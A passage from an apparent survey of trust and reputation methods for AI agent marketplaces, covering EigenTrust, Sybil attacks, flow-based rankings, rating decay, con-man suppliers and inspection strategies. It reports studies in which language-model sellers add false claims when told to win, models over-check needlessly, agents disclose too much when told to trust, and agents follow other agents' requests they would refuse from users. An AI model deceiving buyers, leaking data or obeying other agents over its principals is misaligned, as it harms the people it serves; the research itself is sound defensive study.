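| B | 2 with A, 2 with C | A 0.5, C 0.5 |
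| C | 4 with A, none with B | A 1 |

All three start with a score of 1/3. In each round, every agent passes its whole score to the others according to its shares. In the first round, A receives half of B's score and all of C's, so its new score is 0.5. Each round multiplies the list of scores by the table of shares, and over repeated rounds the scores approach fixed values.

The algorithm also mixes in a set of *pre-trusted* agents. In each round, ratings determine only a share 1 − *a* of the scores, and the algorithm hands the remaining share *a* to the pre-trusted set. The last two rows below use *a* = 0.2:

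| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After round 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| After round 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| After round 3 | 0.438 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| Final, no pre-trusted agent | 0.421 | 0.316 | 0.263 |
| Final, A pre-trusted | 0.490 | 0.294 | 0.216 |
| Final, C pre-trusted | 0.392 | 0.235 | 0.373 |

The pre-trusted set protects against closed groups. Suppose agents D and E join and rate only each other. Without a pre-trusted set, they keep the two fifths of the total score they started with. If A is pre-trusted, D and E pass only 80% of their score back to each other each round and receive nothing from anyone else, so their score shrinks towards 0.

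But the choice of pre-trusted agents also affects how everyone else ranks. B ranks above C if A is pre-trusted, and below C if C is pre-trusted, even though the ratings are the same. Whoever picks the pre-trusted agents assumes, before the registry holds any evidence, that they are honest. This assumption works like a prior, except that one party chooses it for every user.

A group can also get around the protection by dividing the work. Suppose B does careful jobs for A and gets all of A's praise, while B and C rate only each other. If A is pre-trusted, C scores 0.36 and A scores 0.2, even if C has never done an honest job. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues report that EigenTrust works very well against three kinds of malicious group but poorly against one that combines two kinds of malicious participant.

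EigenTrust gives an agent that nobody has rated a score of 0 unless it is pre-trusted, the same score as an agent whose jobs have all failed. (If a newcomer has no ratings to give, its own score goes to the pre-trusted agents.) Users who always choose the agent with the highest score will never try a newcomer.

The buyer's agent also can't compare these scores with its threshold of 0.8. The scores always add up to 1, so in a market of a thousand agents the average is 0.001. The agent can use them to rank suppliers, but not to estimate how likely a supplier is to do a job well.

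### Manufactured identities

In a *Sybil attack*, one party runs many false identities to fake ratings or gain influence. John Douceur argued in 2002 that a network can almost never rule out such attacks unless a central authority vouches for its members' identities.

In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no *symmetric* scoring method can resist fake identities, apart from trivial methods that give every agent the same score. A symmetric method uses only the pattern of ratings. As Traupman explains, if all the agents swapped names, each would keep its score. A plain average is symmetric, and so is EigenTrust without pre-trusted agents.

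To see why, suppose C has a poor score. It creates a false copy of every other agent and copies all the ratings, including the ones C gave and received. The network now has two identical halves that meet at C. Swapping the halves would change nothing, so a symmetric method must give the best agent and its false copy the same score. C owns the copy and can do business under the copy's name. On Base, copying a supplier's fifty ratings would cost about 14 cents, plus the price of the accounts.

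A list of pre-trusted agents breaks the symmetry, because C can copy an agent's ratings but not its place on the list. An observer without such a list can break it by starting from its own dealings.

### Scores from the observer's own position

Trust can be modeled as water flowing through pipes from the observer to the target. Each pipe stands for one agent's trust in another and has a limited capacity. The target's score is the *maximum flow*, the most water that can reach it.

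Zhang and colleagues illustrate how this limits a Sybil attack. Two honest agents each have one link, with a capacity of 10, to an attacker's group of identities. The attacker can add identities and raise the capacities among them to 1,000, but no more than 20 can flow in from outside unless it wins more trust from honest agents.

AgentValve turns this limit into a limit on payments. A payment goes through only if the buyer and supplier have enough free capacity between them, and it occupies that capacity until the buyer reports back. A good report frees the capacity, and a bad one uses it up permanently. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, the amount that honest clients could lose stayed within the limit, and approving a common payment cost $0.04 to $0.21. However, the limit covers only the money paid. The buyer's agent would lose most of its 40 through bad records spreading in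 its accounts, which AgentValve doesn't prevent. Like EigenTrust, AgentValve also assumes a starting set of honest agents, which it calls TrustRoots. New suppliers can pay for a first link from one of them.

According to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021), Cheng and Friedman showed that certain asymmetric methods resist Sybil attacks. But tests of a payment-based ranking system show that starting from the observer isn't enough by itself.

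#### Anduin

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) ranks suppliers using payments instead of ratings. Its dataset contains 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million, that agents made through x402 over 157 days. To assess a supplier for a given buyer, Anduin looks for other buyers who have paid both that supplier and a supplier the given buyer already uses.

Suppose the buyer's agent has paid $4 to a translation service. A second buyer has paid $8 to the service and $8 to the supplier being judged, and a third buyer has paid $1 to each. The plain maximum flow to the supplier is 4, because the buyer's own payment limits it. This limit makes many suppliers tie, so Ramji and colleagues prefer an "amplified" version. It multiplies the capacity of the buyer's payment by the number of other buyers who connect the service to the supplier, which gives 8 here.

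An attacker can pay its own supplier from its own accounts for little more than the transaction fees. But to be rated at 8, it also has to pay the translation service at least $8, which it can't get back. Ramji and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of false identities, as long as the attacker controls none of the suppliers the buyer already uses.

They tested the rankings on 813 buyers who went on to pay a new supplier within 30 days. Each buyer had 381 candidates on average. Ramji and colleagues checked how often a method put the buyer's actual choice first, and calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to reach a given rank for all 813 buyers:

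| Basis of the ranking | Actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of buyers who share a supplier with the observer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Money spent by those buyers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The second and third methods also start from the observer but are cheap to manipulate. One counts a false buyer as soon as it makes a tiny payment to the shared supplier, and the other counts money the attacker pays itself. Amplified flow predicts almost as well as the better of the two and costs 23 times as much to manipulate.

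The $8,259 cost is a fifth of what the 813 buyers had spent in total, but an attacker needn't target them all. Reaching first place for the biggest spender, who had spent $12,612, would cost only $291. The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker. That assumption fails for a strategic supplier that does good work only until a big order arrives, because real customers pay for the work that earns its rating.

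Anduin correctly predicted what buyers would buy next, which isn't the same as finding the supplier that would do the best work, so a popular but careless supplier could rank high. A new supplier stays unrated until a connected buyer tries it, and a new buyer sees no ratings.

### Ratings that fade

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a registry of ratings for agents, tools and data sources. Anyone can read it, but raters need a key. Cairn uses the beta rule with two changes. The evidence behind a score halves every three days, and the published score moves towards 0.5 when little evidence remains.

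If *n* is the remaining evidence, measured in full-strength ratings, Cairn's confidence is *c* = *n*/(*n* + 3). With a beta estimate of *p*, the published score is

*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × 0.5.

If all 42 ratings are new, the supplier with 40 good jobs and 2 bad ones has a beta estimate of 0.93 and a Cairn score of 0.90. Without new ratings, the Cairn score falls to 0.86 after three days and just below 0.80 after six. This rate of decay is sensible for an online service that might break at any time, but much too fast for a supplier whose configuration hasn't changed.

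The formula also adjusts for limited evidence twice, because the beta rule already starts at 0.5. A new supplier needs nine good ratings to score above 0.8, compared with four under the beta rule alone. The buyer's agent would do better to apply its own prior to the underlying ratings, which Cairn makes available.

Cairn gives an unrated agent a score of 0.5 with a confidence of 0, so readers can tell it apart from an agent that often fails. The buyer's agent can then use its own default trust of 0.6 for the unrated agent. An EigenTrust score of 0 might mean either no evidence or bad evidence, so the buyer's agent can't tell when to use its default. But Cairn's recommendations leave out agents with a confidence below 0.3, so a newcomer needs about two full-strength ratings to be recommended.

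#### Tests with dishonest raters

Chard and colleagues simulated honest agents and five other kinds: unreliable agents, agents that always lied, slanderers that gave all others the lowest rating, groups that praised only one another, and agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad. The final scores of unreliable agents were, on average, within 0.017 of their true success rates. Cairn detected 95% of the agents that turned bad during the simulation.

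How well Cairn identified liars depended on how agents used the scores. When agents chose partners at random, it identified the liars perfectly, scoring 1.00 on a measure that counts both missed liars and false alarms. When they refused all partners below a fixed score and confidence, this fell to 0.07. The refused agents got no more work, so there was no new evidence to expose the liars among them. A single observer that refuses every stranger has the same problem.

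Slanderers did little harm until they neared half of all raters, at which point Cairn rated nearly all the honest agents untrustworthy. Chard and colleagues didn't simulate Sybil attacks, which they call a fundamental threat. If one person can get many keys, most raters may be dishonest even when most people are honest.

They also tried Cairn's rating method on Moltbook, a social network for agents. A language model judged 14,966 comments by 5,000 agents. Its ratings had almost no correlation with the upvotes the agents had received (0.03), but a strong correlation with a second model's ratings (0.85). Nobody checked either model's ratings against real outcomes.

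Users may also miss the warnings in the registry. When Cairn searched for tools to suit a task, its top five results included the right tool only 34% of the time if that tool had mostly bad ratings, compared with 72% for other tools. A tool's absence from the results doesn't show that it is safe.

### A record for each kind of work

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose keeping a separate record, or "card", for each kind of task. Each entry also shows how strictly the work was checked. In their example, a client needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. One agent has 500 debugging jobs, 92% of them successful, and ten security jobs that only an automated scanner checked. Another has 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits, and human experts confirmed that 85% of the audits were good.

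A single score would probably rank the first agent higher. AgentReputation leaves out the debugging jobs and ranks the second agent higher, because its security record is longer and more reliable. AgentReputation could also require a bigger deposit from the first agent or refuse it the job.

The drawback of separate cards is that each one holds less evidence. An agent with 500 good debugging jobs is almost a newcomer when it applies for an audit, although it may be better at programming than a true newcomer. The buyer's agent could give those jobs a small weight, as it does with the record of a similar agent.

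The levels of strictness are ranked but have no numerical values, so an observer can't work out how many scanner checks are worth one expert review. Chishti and colleagues leave that question open, along with how newcomers should start. They haven't tested the design experimentally, so there is no evidence yet on how well it withstands manipulation.

### Penalties based on complaints

Some platforms own their registry and can lower a seller's rating themselves, but they may not know which sellers are lying, because honest sellers get complaints too. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty for this situation in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*.

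A seller's reputation *r* lies between 0 and 1 and slowly recovers by itself. If *D* is the seller's complaint rate, the platform subtracts

*k* × (1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ).

The tolerance τ protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. In the main case, about 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake and τ is 7.5%, so an honest seller normally receives no penalty. The constant *k* sets the overall severity, and λ makes the penalty harsher for sellers with a good reputation, because Yang and colleagues assume customers check trusted sellers less carefully and so complain less often about the same lie. With their λ of 3.6, the penalty for each excess complaint is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with a reputation of 0.

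They tested the penalty in simulated markets where four language models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) wrote product listings. Simply asking for honesty didn't work. When the models were told to win at all costs, 43% to 93% of the claims they added were false, depending on the model and the wording of the request.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under the new penalty, compared with 96% under the beta rule, 91% under a constant penalty, and 89% under the new penalty without the tolerance. The new penalty also gave the best overall result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models.

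However, the penalty barely changed how much the models lied. They lied less only when each drop in their rating was also followed by a note telling them to reconsider what might have caused it. The note didn't mention honesty. When the models kept this lesson in memory, false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A neutral note at the same moments had no effect. Without the memory, the models went back to lying whenever their rating recovered.

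This weakens the case that reputation deters language-model agents, at least for these older models. A falling rating changed their conduct only when other software drew their attention to it. The seller's operator controls that software, and an operator who profits from false claims has little reason to add the note. Without the note, a lower rating can protect buyers only by sending fewer of them to the seller.

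A careful liar can also keep its complaints just below the tolerance and avoid the penalty. Yang and colleagues calculate that the harm from this is small in their main case, at 0.023 on a scale where 1 means every buyer is misled. If false complaints become four times as common, the harm rises to 0.125. When the models were told to try this strategy, they lied too much and their ratings collapsed.

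The reverse attack may be more dangerous. A competitor with many false identities could file enough complaints to push an honest seller above the tolerance. If the platform accepts complaints only from accounts that have bought the product, each false complaint costs the competitor a purchase.

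## Finding and correcting overtrust

Suppose the buyer's agent rates a supplier at 0.9, gives it a job and gets back a ruined file. This may be bad luck, because a supplier that really succeeds 90% of the time still ruins one file in ten. But if the supplier's true success rate is below the threshold of 0.8, and the buyer's agent relied on it only because the estimate was too high, the mistake is *overtrust*. A single outcome can't show which it was:

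| True success rate | Estimate | This job | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | fails | Bad luck |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | fails | Overtrust |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | succeeds | Overtrust, hidden by good luck |
| 0.85 | 0.97 | either | Estimate too high, but delegating was right |

In the last row, the error does no harm at a threshold of 0.8. If the records were going into a tax filing, the threshold would be 0.95. The buyer's agent would still delegate, and the buyer would lose 20 per job on average.

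### Testing the estimates

The buyer's agent can test many of its estimates together, even though it can't observe a supplier's true success rate. Estimates are *calibrated* if about 90% of jobs rated 0.9 succeed, about 80% of those rated 0.8 succeed, and so on. To test this, the agent has to write down its estimate before each job and later group the jobs by estimate.

Twenty jobs can be enough to reveal a large error in ratings. If suppliers rated 0.9 really succeed 90% of the time, there is only a 4% chance that 15 or fewer of the twenty jobs go well. If they succeed 70% of the time, the chance is 76%. Detecting small errors takes far more data. Even over a hundred jobs, suppliers correctly rated 0.9 can easily have anywhere from 84 to 96 successes.

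An agent can also pass the test without being able to tell suppliers apart. If it rates every supplier at the market average of 0.86, 86% of its jobs will succeed, but it will never notice the suppliers below 0.8. It should also check that the suppliers it rates highly do better than the others.

Picking the most promising suppliers can cause overtrust. Suppose every supplier in a market succeeds 75% of the time, and the buyer's agent hires those that complete five trial jobs without a failure. About 24% of suppliers do this by luck. The beta rule estimates their success rate at 6/7, or 0.86, but they still succeed only 75% of the time, and the buyer loses 2.5 per job. A stronger prior would have prevented this, because the suppliers don't differ.

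#### Outcomes that nobody sees

The test only covers jobs that the buyer's agent delegated. This limitation matters more for detecting excessive caution than for detecting overtrust, since an agent can only overtrust the suppliers it uses. Failures that nobody notices are a bigger problem.

In an earlier example, a supplier succeeds 70% of the time, but the buyer's agent misses half of the failures. The agent's estimate of the success rate settles at 0.85. This estimate passes the calibration test because the missed failures also raise the observed success rate to 85%.

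The buyer's agent can correct this by thoroughly checking a random sample of finished jobs. If 30 of 100 sampled jobs are bad, the true success rate is probably between 0.61 and 0.79. At a cost of 2 per check, the agent spends 200 to learn that it is losing about 5 per job, and it recovers that money by avoiding 40 more jobs. The sample has to be random because checking only suspicious files would overstate the failure rate, and checking only short ones might understate it.

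Help can also hide failures. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, test language models on decisions about imperfect partners. In one scenario, delegating a job shows how the partner performs, while paying for a backup guarantees the result but reveals nothing about the partner. They also point out that success with guidance is limited evidence that a partner can work alone. If the buyer's agent repairs a file before using it, the agent should record what the supplier delivered, not the repaired result.

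### Where overtrust comes from

A default that was once accurate can become too high. The earlier default of 0.86 came from 43 good jobs in 50 trials of strangers. If only 12 of the next 20 go well, the average over all 70 falls to 0.79, but the average over the last 20 is 0.60. An agent that never recalculates will keep using 0.86 and giving strangers full-size jobs.

Another cause is a proxy that keeps its influence after direct evidence arrives. Suppose certified suppliers typically succeed in 95% of jobs, and the buyer's agent always averages this figure with the supplier's own record. A certified supplier that has succeeded in 70% of a thousand jobs then gets a rating of about 0.825, so the agent keeps hiring it and losing 5 per job. The stereotype method described earlier counts the proxy as only two imagined jobs, so its influence fades as real jobs accumulate.

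The target's own statements can have the same effect. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a language-model agent reported its confidence to a user who was deciding whether to delegate. Where theory predicts that the agent will always claim high confidence, it did so in about 72% of the cases where its actual confidence was low. The buyer's agent can treat such claims as forecasts and test their calibration. If 70% of the jobs that a supplier calls certain succeed, the buyer's agent can read "certain" from that supplier as a 70% chance of success.

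Overtrust can also occur when a target's record describes an earlier version of it, or when the target built a good record in order to exploit the resulting trust.

### How long an old record misleads

Suppose a supplier has done 95 good jobs and 5 bad ones, so its estimated chance of success is 96/102, or 0.94. Its operator then changes the configuration, and the supplier succeeds only half the time. Each further job costs the buyer 15 on average.

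If the buyer's agent keeps all the evidence, each job adds half a success and half a failure on average. After *n* jobs the estimate is

(96 + 0.5*n*) / (102 + *n*),

which falls to 0.8 when *n* is 48. By then the buyer has lost 720 on average.

The agent can shorten this delay with a *forgetting factor*, the share of its weight that an old outcome keeps whenever a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the latest outcome counts as 1, the one before as 0.9, the one before that as 0.81, and so on. These weights add up to at most 10, however long the record is. The supplier's record then counts as about 9.5 successes and 0.5 failures, and its estimate is 10.5/12, or 0.875. After the change, the average estimate falls from 0.875 to 0.838, 0.804 and then 0.773, so it is below 0.8 after three jobs, at an expected loss of 45.

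Other factors give these results:

| Forgetting factor | Estimate before the change | Jobs until it reaches 0.8 or less | Expected loss | Highest possible estimate | Failures in a row that disqualify a perfect supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (keep everything) | 0.94 | 48 | 720 | close to 1 | 25 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 7 | 105 | 0.95 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.875 | 3 | 45 | 0.92 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 1 | 15 | 0.86 | 1 |

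(The figure of 25 is for a supplier with a hundred good jobs and no failures.)

The last two columns show the drawbacks. With a factor of 0.9, the estimate can never exceed 11/12, or 0.92. The buyer's agent could therefore never delegate the tax-filing job, which requires 0.95, even to a supplier with a thousand good jobs and no bad ones. For a supplier that steadily succeeds 95% of the time, the estimate also varies about twice as much as one based on the last hundred jobs at full weight. A supplier that succeeds 84% of the time would earn the buyer 2 per job, but its average estimate would be only 0.78.

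#### Looking for a change

*Change detection* avoids the low ceiling. The buyer's agent keeps the whole record at full weight but watches for recent results that don't fit it. For example, it might raise an alarm whenever three of the last ten jobs have failed. If the supplier still succeeds 95% of the time, any given set of ten jobs has about a 1% chance of triggering the alarm. If the supplier has dropped to 50%, the third failure comes after about six jobs, by which time the buyer has lost 90. The agent can then discard the old record or give it much less weight.

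This method is slower than a forgetting factor of 0.9, but it leaves the supplier at 0.94 as long as nothing changes. It is worse at noticing a gradual decline. A supplier whose success rate slips to 75% fails three or more jobs out of ten only 47% of the time. Across ten separate sets of ten jobs, there is also an 11% chance of at least one false alarm. An alarm is therefore a better reason to inspect the next few files, or to ask for proof of the configuration, than to drop the supplier at once.

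If several suppliers run on the same model, an alarm about one is a reason to check the others, because a model update may have affected them all.

### Targets that exploit the update rule

Forgetting helps against a supplier that turns bad and stays bad, but much less against one that keeps alternating between honest work and cheating. Salehi-Abari and White's *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems* models the alternating kind as a "con-man" that cooperates a fixed number of times, cheats once, and repeats the cycle.

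In one example, Bob sells flour to Carol's bakery. Carol orders 50 kg a day and doubles the order after ten good deliveries. Bob then sends 100 kg of bad flour, and Carol goes back to 50 kg. After ten more days of good flour, she doubles the order again, and Bob sends another bad batch. Carol reacts to each betrayal without recognizing the pattern.

Salehi-Abari and White ran 400 dealings between a con-man and an agent using one of three existing trust models. Two of these were FIRE and Regret, which average past outcomes and give recent ones more weight. In FIRE's case, an outcome loses half its weight after five more dealings. Scores run from −1 to 1:

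| Honest dealings before each betrayal | Share of honest dealings | Regret's score | FIRE's lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 97% | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 98% | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The third model, which Yu and Singh published in 2000, was meant to make trust slow to build and quick to lose. Its settings gave a betrayal ten times the weight of an honest dealing, yet con-men that cheated after every 20 or more honest dealings still ended up trusted. This happens because, when trust is above 0.5, each betrayal doubles the gap between the score and 1, while each honest dealing shrinks the gap by 5%. Fourteen honest dealings reduce the gap by more than half, so an agent that cheats every fifteenth time becomes more trusted with each cycle.

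In *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (2010), Salehi-Abari and White report that their simulations imply that con-men can always exploit these three models.

#### Harsher punishment

Their remedy changes the update rule after each betrayal, so that later betrayals lower trust more and honest dealings raise it less. In the example, Carol's competitor Alice similarly cuts her order to 40 kg after the first bad delivery and requires twice as many good deliveries before she increases it. She cuts the order again with every cycle and cancels the contract after five. In the simulations, the new rule gave all the con-men low scores, however long they behaved well between betrayals.

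But the rule only receives a list of good and bad outcomes. A con-man that cheats after every 20 honest dealings has the same success rate as an honest supplier that makes a mistake in one job out of 21. The harsher rule would probably reject the honest supplier too, even though that supplier would earn the buyer 160 over those 21 jobs.

When all stakes are equal, Regret's scores are accurate. A score of 0.81 on its scale corresponds to a success rate of 91%, which is how often that con-man behaves well. The con-man does its damage by cheating when the stakes are high, and these models don't account for stakes.

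#### Weighting outcomes by their stakes

Suppose a supplier does ten jobs at a tenth of the usual stakes, earning the buyer 1 on each, and then ruins a full-size job. The buyer loses 30 over the cycle. If every job counts equally, the estimate afterwards is 11/13, or 0.85, and the buyer's agent delegates again. If each small job counts for a tenth of a large one, the record amounts to one success and one failure, and the estimate is 0.5.

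Weighting bad behavior in an agent's record works only after the first betrayal, because before then there is none to weight. A cap on exposure limits the damage from every betrayal, including the first.

#### Capping the possible loss

The buyer's agent could decide to risk no more than 4 on a new supplier, plus whatever profit that supplier has already brought in. If the possible gain is always a quarter of the possible loss, as in the original case, each good job at the cap raises it by 25%. After eleven such jobs, the cap is 46.6, and the agent can offer a full-size job, which has a possible loss of 40. If the supplier cheats then, the buyer still has a small overall profit. The buyer can never be down by more than 4, whatever the supplier's intentions and however wrong the estimate is.

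The drawback is that even a good supplier gets smaller orders for its first eleven jobs. The cap must also cover the total of all unfinished jobs, because if the agent places three orders before inspecting the first, the supplier can ruin all three. Salehi-Abari and White's *DART* lists this kind of attack, which exploits the delay before a bad outcome affects the attacker's reputation, alongside cheating on large deals after behaving well on small ones.

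They also distinguish attacks by how much the attacker needs to know. Some work only if the observer has chosen certain settings and the attacker knows them, while the most dangerous ones work without this knowledge. A rule resists an attack only if it still works when the attacker knows the rule and its settings. A cap on exposure still works, because a supplier who knows the cap can't steal more than it allows.

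### When to stop checking

Inspecting every job would reveal a change or a betrayal at once, but it might cost more than the supplier's work is worth. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models trust as the decision to check less often.

Their players meet for about 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 per round, and a player that cheats a cooperator gains 2 while the victim loses 1. Checking what the partner did lowers a player's payoff by 0.25. A *tit-for-tat* player copies its partner's last move, so it must check every round. A *trusting* player begins with tit-for-tat, but once its partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, the player cooperates automatically and checks only a quarter of the rounds, at random. If it catches the partner cheating, it returns to tit-for-tat.

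Over 50 rounds with an honest partner, checks reduce tit-for-tat's payoff by 12.5 and the trusting player's by about 3.7. Han and colleagues also included a defector designed to exploit trust, which cooperates until it has earned trust and then always cheats. On average it cheats a trusting player about four times before a check reveals it, whereas tit-for-tat loses only one round. The trusting player therefore loses about 3 more than tit-for-tat against this defector but saves almost 9 with an honest partner.

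Han and colleagues let players copy the more successful strategies in a population of 100. Trusting players were the most common type when checks cost up to about 0.3. If checks cost much more, players that always defected took over. Trusting players did best when they checked at an intermediate frequency, because checking too often wasted money and checking too rarely let other types outcompete them. When checks had a moderate cost, those types included the defector designed to exploit trusting players.

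Stakes and the length of the game also mattered. In shorter games of about 20 rounds, trusting players did well at moderate stakes, but the exploiting defectors dominated when the stakes were a thousand times higher. In longer games, trusting players succeeded over a wider range of stakes.

#### How often to check a supplier

The buyer's agent can work out how often it must check jobs at random to deter a strategic supplier. The supplier in the earlier example gains 9 by skimping, because it earns 12 instead of 3, but would lose later jobs worth 30 if caught. The agent therefore has to check with a probability above 9/30, or 0.3. If skimping earned 24, the probability would have to exceed 0.7. If it earned 60, even checking every job after completion wouldn't deter the supplier, and the agent would need escrow or a cap.

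The supplier may know how likely a check is without knowing which jobs the agent will check. By contrast, the defectors in the model knew exactly when their partners began to trust them. Han and colleagues call this the worst case for trust and advise trusting players not to reveal when they begin to trust.

#### Mistakes that pass unnoticed

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to other games and added accidental defections. Two tit-for-tat players stop cooperating after the first accident because each starts punishing the other. A trusting player often misses the accident and keeps cooperating. In all the games studied, less checking helped cooperation when accidents were moderately common.

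An agent playing tit-for-tat overreacts to single defections, so it benefits from not seeing some of them. Hidden failures don't help the buyer's agent in this way. If it updates an estimate of the supplier's reliability, it can count an accident as one failure and keep working with the supplier, so it loses nothing by seeing the accident except the resources used for the check.

#### How language models decide what to check

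In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured how much language models check a teammate. Four agents have to find a password made up of the answers to four puzzles, and each knows only one answer. An agent can pay a coin to check another's puzzle. An agent that volunteers a wrong password dies, and if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one at random. Three of the agents ran on the model being tested, and Chen scripted the fourth.

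The table shows the average number of checks per game. The first column is for agents that remember nothing from earlier games:

| Model | No memory | Teammate always reliable | Teammate failed in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
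| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four larger models learned to check a reliable team much less. When a teammate failed twice after three good games, Opus increased its checks from 1.3 back to 2.5. After an early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed more of their checks at the teammate that had failed, while the Claude models rechecked the whole team.

The Claude models trusted a teammate much less after two failures in a row than after two failures far apart. With Sonnet, 57% of checks went to the unreliable teammate when the failures were consecutive, compared with 24% when they were far apart. Chen notes that simply counting the evidence wouldn't produce this difference. But an observer that allows for its partner changing has good reason to give more weight to failures that come together.

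The model that never learned to trust did worst in every scenario with failures. Almost all its deaths resulted from the penalty for not volunteering, so its poor performance is partly due to the rules. Delaying an order for a day to check a supplier usually does a buyer much less harm.

Chu and Huang compared seven models' decisions with the best possible ones in 324 scenarios, each with three decisions in a row. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 97% of scenarios, and the other models did so in 57 to 82%. In 32 scenarios, checking wasn't worth its cost at the start, but Claude Sonnet 5 still paid for a check in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. More than half of all unnecessary checks would have been useless even if they were free, because no result could have led to a better decision. In one case, models paid 0.30 for a check that reduced the expected loss by only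 0.046.

In that part of the test, the models were often needlessly cautious, although some also skipped useful checks. When Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities in some of the scenarios, this fixed certain errors but introduced others. The buyer's operator would do better to put the calculation in ordinary code than to give the model a probability and let it decide. The models also got a full statement of the costs and rules, which real agents rarely get.

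### Trust between agents in one system

Designers often build agents that work for the same organization to trust each other from the start. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such trust makes agents reveal too much. In each scenario, one agent held sensitive information and another asked for help with a task. For example, a project manager needed the total payroll for a budget but not anyone's individual salary.

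Xu and colleagues varied trust at three levels, which they labelled 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, by changing what the first agent's instructions said about the other. At the extremes, it might read that it didn't trust an employee at all or that it trusted him very much. They ran 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios and measured how often the first agent disclosed more than the task required:

| Model | Low trust | Default trust | High trust |
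|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

The rate of excessive disclosure also depended on the software framework that connected the agents. With DeepSeek at low trust, it was 12% in one framework and 38% in another.

Xu and colleagues then tested two defences with DeepSeek and Llama. One divided sensitive information among several agents, so that no single agent could reveal all of it. The other added a guardian agent that reviewed outgoing messages and could block or shorten them. At high trust, dividing the information reduced excessive disclosure from 50% to 39% for DeepSeek and from 71% to 38% for Llama. The guardian reduced it to 40% for DeepSeek and 36% for Llama. But at low trust, dividing the information increased excessive disclosure, for example from 12% to 21% for DeepSeek. They attribute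 this increase to the extra messages that dividing the information requires, which their strict measure counts as slight exposure.

The experiment shows that including a statement about trust in a model's instructions can change what the model discloses. The agents had no memory of earlier dealings, so it doesn't show that trust earned through good conduct has the same effect. Some disclosures may also have been reasonable. In one scenario, an employee needs the password to rescue gold from a burning warehouse. Xu and colleagues also claim that trust improved task success, but their success figures for Llama are the same as its disclosure figures, so those figures aren't evidence of a separate benefit.

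There doesn't seem to be a direct replication with newer models yet. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) objects that both defences work around the trust level without changing how the system calculates it. It also criticizes using a single trust score, which can't identify an agent that cooperates willingly but is often wrong.

Researchers have also found that language models sometimes carry out requests from other agents that they would refuse from a user. A system can therefore become less safe when one agent passes on another's request, even if neither has a record that would justify the extra trust.

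*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proposes screening the messages between agents with simple classifiers trained to recognize six kinds of problem, such as false statements, contradictions and irrelevant content. The classifiers use the way a language model distributes its attention over a message. They separated good messages from bad ones more clearly than a language model did when asked to rate them.

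The system blocks suspicious messages and records who sent them. It can then calculate each agent's rate of violations over a chosen period and restrict agents that keep causing problems. But a plausible false message that passes the filter counts as a good one in the sender's record, so the designer still needs to check some accepted messages against the facts.

Within one system, the designer can also give each permission its own threshold. The payroll agent might trust the project manager at 0.9 to use a total correctly, which is enough if misusing a total would do little harm. If leaking individual salaries would do 190 units of harm and sharing them would bring 10 units of benefit, the threshold for sharing them is 0.95, so the same 0.9 estimate justifies refusing.
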